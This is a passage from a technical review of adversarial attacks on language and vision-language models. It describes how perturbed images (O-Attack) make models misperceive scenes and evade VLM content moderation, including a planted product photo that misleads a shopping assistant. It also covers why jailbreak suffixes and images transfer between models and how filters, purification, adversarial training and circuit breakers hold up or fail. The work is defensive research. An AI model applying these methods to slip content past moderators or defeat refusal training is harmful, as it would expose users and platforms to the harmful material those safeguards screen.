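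To measure success, Nie and colleagues had each target model describe both the altered picture and the target picture. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Any rating above 0.5 counted as a success, so a description could pass without matching every detail of the target scene. But chance matches were rare, because one older attack had a success rate of only 0.6% on the same ten models.

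### Why O-Attack transfers better

Earlier attacks compared pictures using only CLIP's final layer. Nie and colleagues found that several layers before it also represent the meaning of pictures and captions in similar ways, and that some of these resemble the inner layers of VLMs more closely than the final layer does. O-Attack therefore tries to match the target picture in a range of late layers. It also randomly switches off parts of the surrogates during the search so that the perturbation can't depend on any one of them.

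The loss favors perturbations that score similarly on every surrogate. Suppose one perturbation scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 for similarity to the target picture on three surrogates, and another scores 0.68 on all three. The first has a higher average, 0.70, but a variance of 0.08. If the loss subtracts the variance from the average, the first gets 0.62 and the second 0.68, so the attack selects the second. A perturbation that works moderately well on every surrogate is more likely to work on an unfamiliar model than one that works well on only two of them.

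Attacks succeeded more often with more surrogates and with larger perturbations. On six of the commercial models, the success rate rose from about 60% with one surrogate to 81.4% with three, but a fourth added less than a percentage point. The next table shows the effect of the perturbation bound on the same six models.

| Perturbation bound | M-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 12.2% | 47.7% |
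| 12/255 | 29.7% | 67.3% |
| 16/255 | 39.7% | 81.4% |

For jailbreak images, by contrast, letting the attacker change the image more did not reliably improve transfer. Images optimized against eight vision-language models at once transferred no better than images optimized against one, unless the target was nearly identical to one of the attacked models.

The altered pictures also worked with questions that the attacker had not chosen. On a standard set of questions about photographs, the average accuracy of six commercial models fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. Extra reasoning did not reliably protect against the attack. O-Attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 64% of attempts when the model answered without reasoning and in 70% at a high reasoning setting. This may be because the vision system has already misread the picture, so the model reasons about the wrong scene.

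### Why this is easier than a jailbreak

O-Attack and jailbreak images are designed for different goals, so their results only appear to conflict. O-Attack succeeded 77.2% of the time on GPT-5.4, while jailbreak images succeeded on at most 3% of requests to GPT-5.

A perception-changing attack targets something that most vision systems represent in similar ways. Models trained on similar pictures and captions tend to represent a street market similarly, so moving a picture towards "market" in CLIP probably moves it in a similar direction in other models. No ordinary picture means "comply with the next request", so a jailbreak image may have to rely on how one particular language model responds to unusual image vectors, and another model may respond differently.

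Safety training also does little to stop attacks that change what a model perceives in an image. If a model describes a picture of a dog as a market, its answer is wrong but not forbidden. A jailbreak image has to overcome the model's refusal of a harmful request, which the model can still read in plain text. Making the model perceive a market instead of a dog would not, by itself, overcome that refusal.

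### Where the two goals meet

The goals overlap when a model should reject the picture itself. Many services use VLMs to screen uploaded images. Nie and colleagues perturbed pictures containing violence, sexual content, illegal activity or shocking material, then asked two models whether the pictures were unsafe. Averaged over the four categories, GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models' explanations often described harmless scenes. One described a violent picture as people walking near a wall.

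This gets harmful material past a safety check without a jailbreak, because the model follows its rules but misreads the image. Human viewers would still see the original content. The test used the models as moderators, so it does not measure how often the attack would succeed against a service that combines several filters or has people review uploads.

Hiding a picture's content is less useful to someone who wants the model's help with that content. A user might disguise a forbidden diagram as a picture of a market so that the model doesn't refuse to discuss it, but then the model can't explain the diagram.

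A third party who plants an image for someone else's assistant to process may only need the assistant to misperceive the image, without breaking any rule. For example, a seller could alter a product photograph so that a shopping assistant describes a different item. The fall in accuracy on questions about photographs suggests that such an image could work even though the user chooses the question.

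UltraBreak may combine elements of both attacks. Its images contain letter-like shapes, which suggests that other models partly read the images and that the jailbreak may transfer because the models detect similar patterns in them. Cui and colleagues infer this from how the images look, and they did not isolate the effect of the letter-like shapes. Researchers have also jailbroken VLMs with pictures of ordinary typed text, which can be made without gradients.

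## Why do some attacks transfer and others fail to?

An attack transfers when the target responds to it much as the surrogate did, and researchers disagree about what makes two models respond alike. Some attribute it to what models learn from similar data, and others to how models arrange information internally. Others attribute failed transfer to the attacker's search, which can find a perturbation that exploits features specific to the surrogate. Each explanation fits only some of the results on classifiers, text suffixes and jailbreak images.

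### Explanations from image classifiers

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) traces adversarial examples to the training data. A classifier uses any pattern that helps it predict the label, including "non-robust features", which are useful on ordinary pictures but can be reversed by a small change. For example, if the cat photographs in a dataset tend to share a faint texture, a classifier that relies on that texture may label a dog "cat" when an attacker adds the texture to the dog's picture. As Ball and colleagues summarise the theory, different models tend to learn similar non-robust features, so the same attack works on them. The theory predicts that models trained on similar data will share weaknesses even if their designs differ.

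Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, emphasise gradient similarity and model complexity. If an attacker moves the input a small, fixed L2 distance along the surrogate's gradient, the target's score rises by a fraction cos θ of what the best attack of that size would achieve, where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. An attack computed on the toy classifier from the start, whose gradient was (4, −2), would be 99% as effective as the best one against a second classifier with the gradient (3, −1). Against a third with the gradient (1, 3), the fraction is −14%, so the attack would lower the score it was meant to raise.

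The complexity part of the theory predicts that simpler surrogates work better, because a complex model's gradient can change sharply between inputs in ways that other models don't share. Size is a poor measure of complexity here. Cui and colleagues found that larger surrogates generally produced more transferable jailbreak images.

A newer theory explains transfer by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. For example, if a network stores five features as evenly spaced directions in a plane, raising one of them by 1 also raises its two neighbours by 0.31 and lowers the other two by 0.81. If "stripes" is next to "cat", an attacker can raise the cat score by adding stripes. This attack would not transfer to a network that stores "stripes" further from "cat", where adding stripes would lower the cat score.

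Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small networks in which they could calculate the best attack from how the features were arranged. PGD found nearly the same attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes stored in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Transfer between networks rose from 5% to 98% as their feature arrangements became more alike. Correlations in the training data influence the arrangement, which would explain why models trained on similar data share weaknesses.

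*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in toy models, changing superposition changed robustness, and changing robustness changed superposition. Image classifiers trained on photographs also showed the predicted pattern. However, the researchers could not control superposition directly in a real image classifier, so they could test only whether changing robustness changed superposition. They present superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability.

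### Two networks with the same function

Gupta and colleagues tried to explain why text suffixes and adversarial pictures for classifiers can transfer, while jailbreak images for VLMs mostly don't. They distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representation, the list of numbers that a layer computes from the input.

Their argument starts with a network that converts an input x into a representation φ(x) and computes a score from it:

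f(x) = w · φ(x)

One network computes a score from its representation φ(x) of an input x, with the vector w as the weights of the final step. A second network computes the same score from a rotated representation, Q⁻¹φ(x), with final weights Qᵀw, where Q is the rotation matrix. The two rotations cancel, so the networks agree on every input, including altered ones. An attack that changes x therefore harms both equally.

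Now suppose the attacker adds a vector δ directly to the representation. The first network's score changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). These changes are equal only if the rotation Q preserves the component of δ along the final weights w.

A change to a picture can transfer between two networks even when a direct change to their internal representations does not. Suppose the first network represents a picture as (0.2, 0.7), and its score is the first number, 0.2. The second represents the same picture as (0.7, −0.2), and its score is minus the second number, also 0.2. Adding 0.5 to the first number in each representation raises the first network's score to 0.7 but leaves the second's at 0.2, because the second's score doesn't depend on that number. If the attacker instead alters the picture so that the first network represents it as (0.7, 0.7), the second represents it as (0.7,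 −0.7), and both scores rise to 0.7.

How much of an attack survives a random rotation depends on the number of dimensions, H. For a fixed L2 budget, the best attack on the first network points along w. The transfer ratio R is the change in the second network's score divided by the change in the first's, and it equals the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Under a random rotation, Qw is equally likely to point in any direction. In many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so R is usually close to zero. Its average is exactly zero, and its average size is approximately

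√(2 / (πH))

For H = 4,096, a common width for language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this is √(2 / 12,868), or about 1.2%. In two dimensions the average size would be 64%. The sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, so half of the time the attack pushes the second network's score slightly the wrong way.

Gupta and colleagues also give an upper limit on the chance of substantial transfer:

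P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t² / 2)

With H = 4,096 and t = 0.1, the exponent is −4,095 × 0.01 / 2 = −20.475. So the chance that the attack keeps at least 10% of its strength, in either direction, is below 3 in a billion.

The cosine in this argument is the same measure as gradient similarity, because w is the gradient of the score with respect to the representation. Two networks can have identical input gradients even when their gradients with respect to their representations are nearly perpendicular.

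### Attacks on the representations of real models

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on ten ResNet18 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds and each labelled about 95% of a standard set of small photographs correctly. They searched for a single perturbation that would make the networks assign 20 pictures of one class to another chosen class. Perturbations of the pictures worked almost as well on the other networks as on the attacked ones, but perturbations of the numbers inside a layer succeeded on the attacked networks and far less often on the others. Attacks on the first layer they tested sometimes transferred a little, perhaps because the networks were still similar at that depth. Attacking up to seven networks at once made no apparent difference.

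For language models, Gupta and colleagues used a soft prompt of 80 vectors as the representation attack. They divided eight models into three groups by vector length, so that a soft prompt made for one model would fit the others in its group. They attacked each model five times. The soft prompts rarely made the other models in the group more harmful, even when they worked well on the attacked model. Success on the attacked model also varied a lot between runs, which the researchers say limits what they can conclude.

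Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. The team fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets for up to 800 steps, saving a copy every 200 steps, which gave 13 models including the original. Many of the attacks worked as well on the other variants as on the one they were made for. To compare the models' geometry, the team ran the same 100 texts through each model and averaged the cosine similarity between corresponding vectors. The average was above 0.9 for every pair of variants and below 0.05 for independently developed models.

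Two models can organise information in the same way and still have low cosine similarity, because one model's vectors may be rotated relative to the other's. The team therefore also measured centred kernel alignment (CKA), which a rotation doesn't change. Independent models scored from about 0.4 to 0.99, and the fine-tuned variants scored more than 0.99. A pair with high CKA and almost no cosine similarity looks like the rotated networks in the theory. However, the formula in the paper doesn't subtract each model's average vector, so CKA can be high just because a model's vectors all point in roughly the same direction, as they often do in language models.

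*Believing Is Seeing* (2026) also estimates how closely a rotation describes the difference between real models, using three related VLMs from the LLaVA family. After the best-fitting rotation, the models' main directions of activity were 16 to 18 degrees apart on average, compared with 77.6 degrees after a random rotation. But a rotation fitted to mismatched examples still brought them to within 24 to 27 degrees of each other, so much of the apparent agreement did not depend on the models representing the same example in similar ways.

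Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation and call their similarity measures heuristic. They studied only adapter-style VLMs. They infer from the failed transfers that early-fusion models such as Chameleon must represent images differently, but they did not measure those representations.

### Attacks after the projector

Gupta and colleagues also skipped the vision encoder and projector and optimised the vectors that a VLM's language model receives. These attacks transferred to other VLMs, which suggests that ordinary jailbreak images fail to transfer because of the step from pixels to language-model vectors.

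When the team compared VLMs' representations of 100 ordinary photographs just after the projector, no pair of VLMs had similar representations. VLMs with the same type of language model became similar only by the final layer. These results fit poorly with the abstract's claim that representation attacks can transfer when VLMs are sufficiently aligned just after the projector.

One possible explanation is that the measurement and the attack depend on different parts of the model. The measurement uses photographs to test whether two projectors produce similar vectors. An attack that bypasses the projector depends on whether the two language models respond similarly to the same vector, which they could do even if the projectors had little in common. One way to test this conjecture would be to swap projectors between VLMs that share a language model.

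### Are images inputs or representations?

To predict that jailbreak images will fail to transfer, Gupta and colleagues treat text as a VLM's true input and an image as a disturbance of its activations, "akin to a Neuralink implant in a human brain". The mathematical argument needs this assumption because an image's pixels are also part of the input, and two VLMs that computed the same function would be equally vulnerable to a change in them. The assumption is plausible for adapter-style models, whose language models learned from text long before developers attached a projector. But the theory was designed to explain earlier failures of image transfer, so those failures are weak evidence for it.

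Successful image transfer is a better test of the theory. Gupta and colleagues note that earlier successful attacks used meaningful pictures, aimed only for toxic language, or had a specific target instead of working for many requests, and say it is unclear which of these differences matters. UltraBreak, the attack by Cui and colleagues, has none of these features. It starts from random pixels and produces a single image that makes several unrelated VLMs comply with many different requests. Close geometric alignment is therefore either unnecessary for image transfer or more common than the theory assumes. Cui and colleagues did not measure alignment, so their results don't show which is true.

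The text-like patterns in UltraBreak's images may reconcile the two papers. If the patterns transfer because VLMs have learned to read, as Cui and colleagues suggest, the images would work like a text attack. Two models could represent a letter with very different vectors and still respond to it the same way, just as the rotated networks give the same score. The same could be true of the everyday scenes that O-Attack makes models see. But these experiments didn't test whether the models read anything in UltraBreak's images, so this too is conjecture.

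Similar vision encoders might also help image jailbreaks transfer. Many VLMs use CLIP or a similar encoder, and a pattern that strongly affects one encoder may affect others like it. Neither paper tested whether image jailbreaks transfer better between VLMs with the same or similarly trained encoders. Sharing an encoder can't be enough on its own, because Schaeffer and colleagues' images failed to transfer even between VLMs that had one in common. But it might help attacks that don't rely on exact pixel values, such as UltraBreak.

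Image attacks might also transfer more easily if models' representations converge as the models grow, a possibility Gupta and colleagues raise. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue against a strong version of the convergence idea. They found that no linear transformation aligns existing vision and language representations, and they expect the mismatch to persist at any scale. However, two VLMs could still come to represent images similarly even if vision and language representations remain misaligned.

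### What transferable suffixes do inside a model

These theories concern whether two models will respond alike, but they don't identify the response needed for a jailbreak to succeed. Ball and colleagues took 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four models and tried each suffix on requests other than the one it was made for. They then looked for properties that predicted success across the 990,000 combinations per model.

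Three of the properties use the refusal direction. The first is how strongly the request activates that direction before the attacker adds anything. The second is the suffix's push, or how far it moves the activations away from refusal. The third is the orthogonal shift, or how far the suffix moves the activations at right angles to the refusal direction. For example, suppose the activations are two numbers and the first measures refusal. If a suffix changes them from (3, 1) to (1, 2), its push is 2 and its orthogonal shift is 1.

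Ball and colleagues estimated how each property related to success with the others held fixed. A coefficient β in the table means that raising the property by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by e^β.

| Model | Request's alignment with refusal | Push away from refusal | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna-13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
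| Llama-2-7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 |

Attacks with a stronger push succeeded more often on every model. On Qwen, one extra standard deviation of push multiplied the odds of success by about 21, which would raise a 1% chance to about 18%. On Llama 3.2, it multiplied the odds by only 2.9. Requests that strongly activated the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak on three of the four models. Attacks with larger orthogonal shifts succeeded more often on all four models when the team considered the shifts alone, but this relationship reversed on two models once the team accounted for the other properties.

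Similarity in meaning between the request a suffix was made for and the request it was tried on mattered much less. Greater similarity raised the odds of success, but by a factor of at most 1.9 per standard deviation, and similarity alone explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

These results concern transfer between requests on one model. The team had far less data on transfer between models. When they tried Llama 3.2's suffixes on Qwen, push again predicted success (coefficient 1.34), as did a request's weak alignment with refusal (−1.26). The same factors may therefore help a suffix transfer to both new requests and new models, but the evidence on new models comes from one pair of small models, tested in one direction.

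Ball and colleagues measured activations just before the reply, when a model may already be close to refusing or complying. The correlation with push could also arise because a weak refusal signal at that point is a sign that the suffix has worked, rather than the reason it works.

Their two interventions address this only partly. In the first, Vicuna reworded each request ten times, and the team tested whether versions less aligned with refusal were easier to jailbreak. They were, but the correlations were weak. Alignment explained less than 1% of the variation on Qwen (correlation −0.08) and about 3% on Llama 3.2 (−0.18). The second used the altered GCG loss described earlier, which rewarded either push or orthogonal shift and raised the success rate by at most 1.2 percentage points. These results are consistent with both properties having a causal role, but at least 97% of attempts still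 failed.

A related explanation involves the markers that chat software places between the user's message and the model's reply. According to *SALSA*, a 2025 study found that the most universal GCG suffixes were those that most strongly dominated the model's processing at these markers. The same markers follow every request, which could help explain why one suffix can work on many requests.

### Do similar models share jailbreaks?

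In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They tried 33 jailbreak methods on 313 harmful requests, with ten replies per attempt. To measure similarity, they ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in the model's representation. Two models counted as similar if prompts tended to have the same neighbours in both.

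For the most similar pairs of models, an attack's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on the other. This varied among less similar pairs, some of which still shared many jailbreaks. The pattern was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This measure depends on which prompts are neighbours in a model's representation, and rotating the representation doesn't change that. The measure is therefore unaffected by the differences that should stop a soft prompt from transferring. It still predicted how well text jailbreaks transferred, which is what we would expect if text attacks depend on what models compute and not on the directions they use to compute it.

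Angell and colleagues also changed the similarity deliberately. They trained one model on another's answers to harmless questions and on its own refusals of harmful ones. In the clearest case, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the trained model then worked better on the model it imitated, and so did new GCG suffixes. This happened for all three pairs, which is stronger evidence that similarity causes transfer than the comparison of existing models. It also supports the earlier suggestion that Vicuna was a good surrogate for GPT-3.5 because its training data included ChatGPT's replies. But the training changed the models' behaviour as well as their representations, so the experiment doesn't show which change made the attacks transfer better.

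Similar training data doesn't guarantee similar weaknesses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to 75 base models with 1 billion parameters each, which came from 25 pretraining datasets with three random seeds per dataset. They repeated the safety training on the base models with a second seed, for a total of 150 models, and measured how often each one failed to refuse 3,212 existing jailbreak prompts.

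| What two models shared | Correlation between their weaknesses |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Sharing a pretraining run increased the correlation between models much more than sharing a dataset, which added little. This is evidence against a simple version of the theory that models share weaknesses because they learned from the same data. However, the datasets may all have contained similar patterns, which would help explain why the correlation was so high even between unrelated models. Some of that correlation also arises because certain jailbreak templates work well on almost any model.

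Strong attacks usually kept most of their effect on a model from another training run on the same data. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model were only about 7% less effective on the other. But the best template for one model was also the best for the other in just 27% of such pairs. Chang and colleagues did not test gradient-optimised suffixes, which might depend even more on the details of one training run.

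### Overfitting and the shape of the loss

Transfer can also fail because of how the attacker searches. Two models may share many weaknesses, but optimising against the surrogate alone doesn't favour shared weaknesses over ones that only the surrogate has.

In the classifier benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a single-step attack fooled the surrogate on 49.2% of pictures and VGG-16, a different network, on 54.6%. The many-step version described earlier fooled the surrogate on 99.6% but VGG-16 on only 36.5%. The extra steps fitted the attack more closely to the surrogate, which made it transfer less well.

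Suffixes can overfit to a particular request in the same way. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that GCG suffixes with a final loss of at least 1.5 succeeded on other requests 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for suffixes with a lower loss. On one Mistral model, suffixes from ten steps of optimisation worked on 30% of attempts with new requests. Transfer between requests depended heavily on the model, and was below 1% on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B.

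Overfitting is easier to picture if the loss is a landscape whose low points are successful attacks. Suppose one attack lies in a narrow valley, where the loss at distance d from the bottom is 100d², and another lies in a wide valley, where it is d². Both have zero loss on the surrogate. If the target model's valleys are shifted by 0.2, the losses on that model are 4 and 0.04, so the target text has a probability of about 2% with the first attack and 96% with the second.

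RAP, one of the methods Wang and colleagues tested, looks for wide valleys. Before computing each gradient, it adds the small change to the picture that most weakens the attack. It fooled VGG-16 on 87.8% of pictures and ViT on 23.8%, more than twice the rates of the ordinary many-step attack. GRA, described earlier, did slightly worse than RAP on VGG-16 but nearly twice as well on ViT, so transfer depends on more than finding a wide valley.

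Cui and colleagues attribute UltraBreak's success partly to the shape of its loss surface. They plotted the loss for a grid of images around a partly optimised one, varied along two random directions. The surface had sharp fluctuations and scattered low points with the exact-token loss, but was much smoother, with clustered low points, with the loss based on meaning. They conclude that the exact-token loss traps the search in poor solutions once the attacker also requires the image to still work after rotation, resizing and smoothing.

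Their experiments support a trade-off between fitting the surrogate and transferring to other models. On SafeBench, removing the image restrictions raised success on the surrogate from 81.59% to 89.84% but lowered the average on four other models from 71.83% to 51.99%. Keeping the restrictions but returning to the exact-token loss lowered that average from 71.83% to 55.80% and also weakened the attack on the surrogate. The restrictions appear to prevent overfitting, but they work best with the smoother loss.

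The landscape plots are weaker evidence than these comparisons. They follow only two random directions, which cover very little of the space of possible images, and they show the loss on the surrogate, not on a target. Cui and colleagues also found that the smoothest landscapes had sharper minima, so a smooth landscape doesn't guarantee a flat minimum.

### Which explanations compete, and how to test them

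Most of these explanations are compatible because they cover different parts of the process. Shared features and similar representations concern which weaknesses two models have in common, overfitting concerns whether the attacker's search finds one of those weaknesses, and the refusal direction concerns what the attack has to change in the target model. For example, a suffix might transfer because the search didn't overfit to the surrogate and found an input that weakens refusal in both models.

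Gupta and colleagues argue that ordinary jailbreak images fail to transfer because VLMs represent images too differently, whereas Cui and colleagues argue that transferable images exist but earlier methods were bad at finding them. UltraBreak's results favour the second explanation for open models of moderate size, but differences in how models represent images may still determine how hard transferable ones are to find.

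Researchers could separate the two explanations by training several VLMs from the same vision encoder and language model while varying how similar their projectors are. They would then attack one of the models with both ordinary PGD and UltraBreak. If geometry sets the limit, both attacks should fail on the models whose projectors differ most from the attacked model's. If the search is the main problem, UltraBreak should still work on models where PGD fails.

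To test whether VLMs read UltraBreak's images, researchers could train two VLMs that differ only in whether their training pictures contained text, then try the same adversarial image on both. If VLMs do read these images, the attack should work much better on the model trained on pictures containing text.

Researchers could test the role of the refusal direction by selecting suffixes with equal loss on a surrogate but different amounts of push, then trying them on models not used in the selection. If push itself helps suffixes transfer, those with more of it should transfer better. If they don't, push may only be a sign that a suffix worked on the model where researchers measured it.

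## Which defences work, and do they hold against an attacker with gradients?

Filters, rewriting and classifiers stop most attacks that weren't designed to get past them, including suffixes transferred from another model. Few published defences have held against an attacker who knows how they work. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 published defences against such attackers in 2025, and all 12 failed. An attacker who runs their own copy of an open model can also leave out every safeguard outside the weights, so only changes to the weights can help in that case.

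### Perplexity filters

A provider can measure each message's perplexity and reject messages that score too high, as GCG suffixes usually do. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested this on suffixes optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench. One filter measured the perplexity of the whole message, and another measured it in windows of ten tokens. With no filter, the suffixes succeeded on 79% of requests to Vicuna and 96% of those to Guanaco. The filters caught all of these attacks, and at least 99% of those on the other three models tested.

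The filters also rejected ordinary instructions. The whole-message version blocked an average of 6% of these instructions across the five models, and the windowed version blocked 9%, with a high of 16% on Guanaco. Jain and colleagues considered that too many to discard and suggested sending flagged messages to further checks instead.

They then tried attacks designed to pass the filter, but found it hard to optimise a suffix to be both effective and unsurprising. The best version succeeded 52% of the time on average, but only 32% of its prompts passed the windowed filter. Later attacks have done better, including those that Boreiko and colleagues adapted to a much looser limit.

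A perplexity filter doesn't help against jailbreak images. When Rando and colleagues computed perplexity over both image and text tokens in Chameleon, jailbreak images scored slightly lower than ordinary images.

### Rewriting the message

A provider can also have another model paraphrase each message before the chatbot receives it. The paraphrase should keep the meaning of an ordinary request but lose the exact tokens that an attack depends on. When Jain and colleagues used ChatGPT to paraphrase, the success rate of GCG suffixes fell from 79% to 5% on Vicuna and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco. These rates are almost exactly the same as with no attack. ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request, which gave extra protection.

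Paraphrasing lowered the quality of the chatbots' ordinary answers by about 10% on a standard test, and by 15% for Guanaco. ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it, and the chatbot then replied to that answer. Jain and colleagues also showed that an attacker with the paraphraser's weights can defeat the defence. They gave only one example, so there is no success rate, and they expected the attack to be much harder when the paraphraser is secret.

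Retokenisation is a milder change that keeps the text but divides it into different tokens. For example, "studying" might become "study" and "ing". A model that has seen many misspellings and fragments can still read the result, but a suffix that relies on particular tokens may stop working. Randomly breaking up tokens cut the attack's success rate to 52% on both Vicuna and Guanaco but didn't reduce it on Falcon, a third model. It also raised the success rate of harmful requests without a suffix on Vicuna from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the models to refuse only normally tokenised requests. The one adapted attack they tried did no better than the original suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco.

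### Purifying images

The image equivalent of paraphrasing is purification. DiffPure mixes random noise into a picture, then uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, to reconstruct it. The noise should drown out the adversarial pattern, which the generator has no reason to restore. If σ is the noise level, then

noisy picture = √(1 − σ²) × picture + σ × noise

At σ = 0.5, the picture keeps 87% of its original strength. Qi and colleagues purified their four MiniGPT-4 images at three noise levels. The table shows the share of outputs that were toxic. For comparison, the share with an ordinary image was 34.8%.

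| Perturbation bound | Not purified | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| 32/255 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| 64/255 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| No bound | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

Purification removed the whole effect of the unbounded image at every noise level. Surprisingly, it worked least well on the image with the smallest perturbation, although each row depends on a single image. The middle noise level was the most reliable and never left toxicity more than 2.7 percentage points above the ordinary rate. These figures don't measure whether the model could still answer questions about fine detail in a purified image.

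Qi and colleagues optimised the images without purification in place, and they warn that an attack adapted to it might succeed. The history of image classifiers supports their warning. According to Jain and colleagues, defences that cleaned up pictures often only stalled the attacker's optimiser, and attackers who had the weights got past them by changing the optimisation. Some of these defences still made attacks require much more computation.

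### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer searches at each step for a perturbation that breaks the current model, then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite it. For image classifiers, a few gradient steps are enough to find each perturbation. But a single GCG suffix for a language model can take hours to find, so repeating the search throughout training is impractical.

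Jain and colleagues tried a substitute for adversarial training that needs less compute. They mixed harmful prompts written by people into the training data, with refusals as the answers. GCG still succeeded on 95% to 96% of requests. The model had never trained on an optimised suffix, so this result is weak evidence about how well true adversarial training works.

Later methods perturb the token embeddings instead, as a soft prompt does. This takes far less computation, but it isn't obvious why training against vectors that match no real text should help against real tokens. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) studies a linear transformer, a simplified network that here learns to solve regression problems from examples in its prompt. The paper proves an upper limit on the network's error under attack, which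 falls as the perturbations used in training get larger. This suggests why the method works, though the proof doesn't cover real chatbots.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes WARDEN, which gives extra weight to the training examples the model handles worst. If the losses on three attacked examples are 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0, their average is 1.1. Giving the last example 60% of the weight and the others 20% each raises the weighted average to 1.86, so training concentrates on the failure. WARDEN substantially reduced attack success while using about as much compute as earlier embedding methods.

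In a VLM, developers can train the vision encoder in this way without changing the language model. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) compares encoders under an image attack with a bound of 16/255. The attack produced 573 toxic outputs with an ordinary CLIP encoder and 274 with FARE, a version of CLIP trained on perturbed images.

Adversarial training mainly protects against the kinds of attack used in training. *E²AT* (2025) trains a VLM on perturbed images and perturbed text together. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fluctuated during training, and one version still gave harmful answers to 18% of requests in FigStep, an attack that writes the request into the picture as ordinary text.

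### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers disrupt the internal states that a model passes through while writing a harmful answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced them in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. The researchers reasoned that although many different attacks can make a model start a harmful answer, the answer itself depends on similar internal states each time. Disrupting those states should therefore stop attacks that the developer has never seen.

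Training uses two sets of text, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations and proper refusals. For each text, let h be the original model's internal vector and h′ the new model's. The two losses are

rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity of h and h′), for harmful text

retain loss = the distance between h and h′, for ordinary text

If the original vector for a harmful passage is (3, 4), the rerouting loss falls to zero when the new vector is (4, −3), which is perpendicular to it. The model can no longer use its old representation to continue the passage, so it produces a refusal or incoherent text. The retain loss keeps vectors for ordinary text where they were. Training starts with all the weight on rerouting and ends with equal weight on both losses. The training data often includes harmful answers without the requests that led to them, because a request could trigger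 an ordinary refusal and keep the states that training needs to change from appearing.

The table shows how often several attacks succeeded. MT-Bench is a test of conversational ability scored out of 10.

| | Mistral-7B, ordinary safety training | Mistral-7B, trained against GCG | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B, ordinary safety training | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
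| No attack | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Soft prompt | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

Training against GCG protected Mistral from GCG but left it vulnerable to PAIR's reworded requests. Circuit breakers helped against every attack tested, with almost no loss of ability. Their results against soft prompts looked especially strong because that attacker can give the model any input vectors. But other researchers soon found that a slightly modified soft-prompt attack overcame the circuit breakers every time.

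Rando and colleagues tested whether circuit breakers trained only on text would also stop image attacks. They added the circuit breakers to the smaller Chameleon model and optimised new attacks against the protected version.

| Attack | Without circuit breakers | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Separate image per request, one-hot shortcut | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| Separate image per request, embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 3.8% |
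| One image optimised on 20 requests, embedding shortcut | 72.5% | 10.0% |
| Separate GCG text per request | 63.8% | 10.0% |

These attackers had the protected model's gradients, so this is a harder test than replaying old images. The results also support the idea that attacks through pictures and text lead to similar internal states. However, the attacks kept their usual objective and weren't designed to get round circuit breakers. The protected model often produced gibberish, which the judges sometimes marked as harmful, so Rando and colleagues didn't count answers containing many special characters as successes.

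In the strongest later test of circuit breakers, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted a text-only attack to the defence and succeeded on every HarmBench request. It is still unclear whether an adapted image would work as well, but an attacker who can succeed with text doesn't need one.

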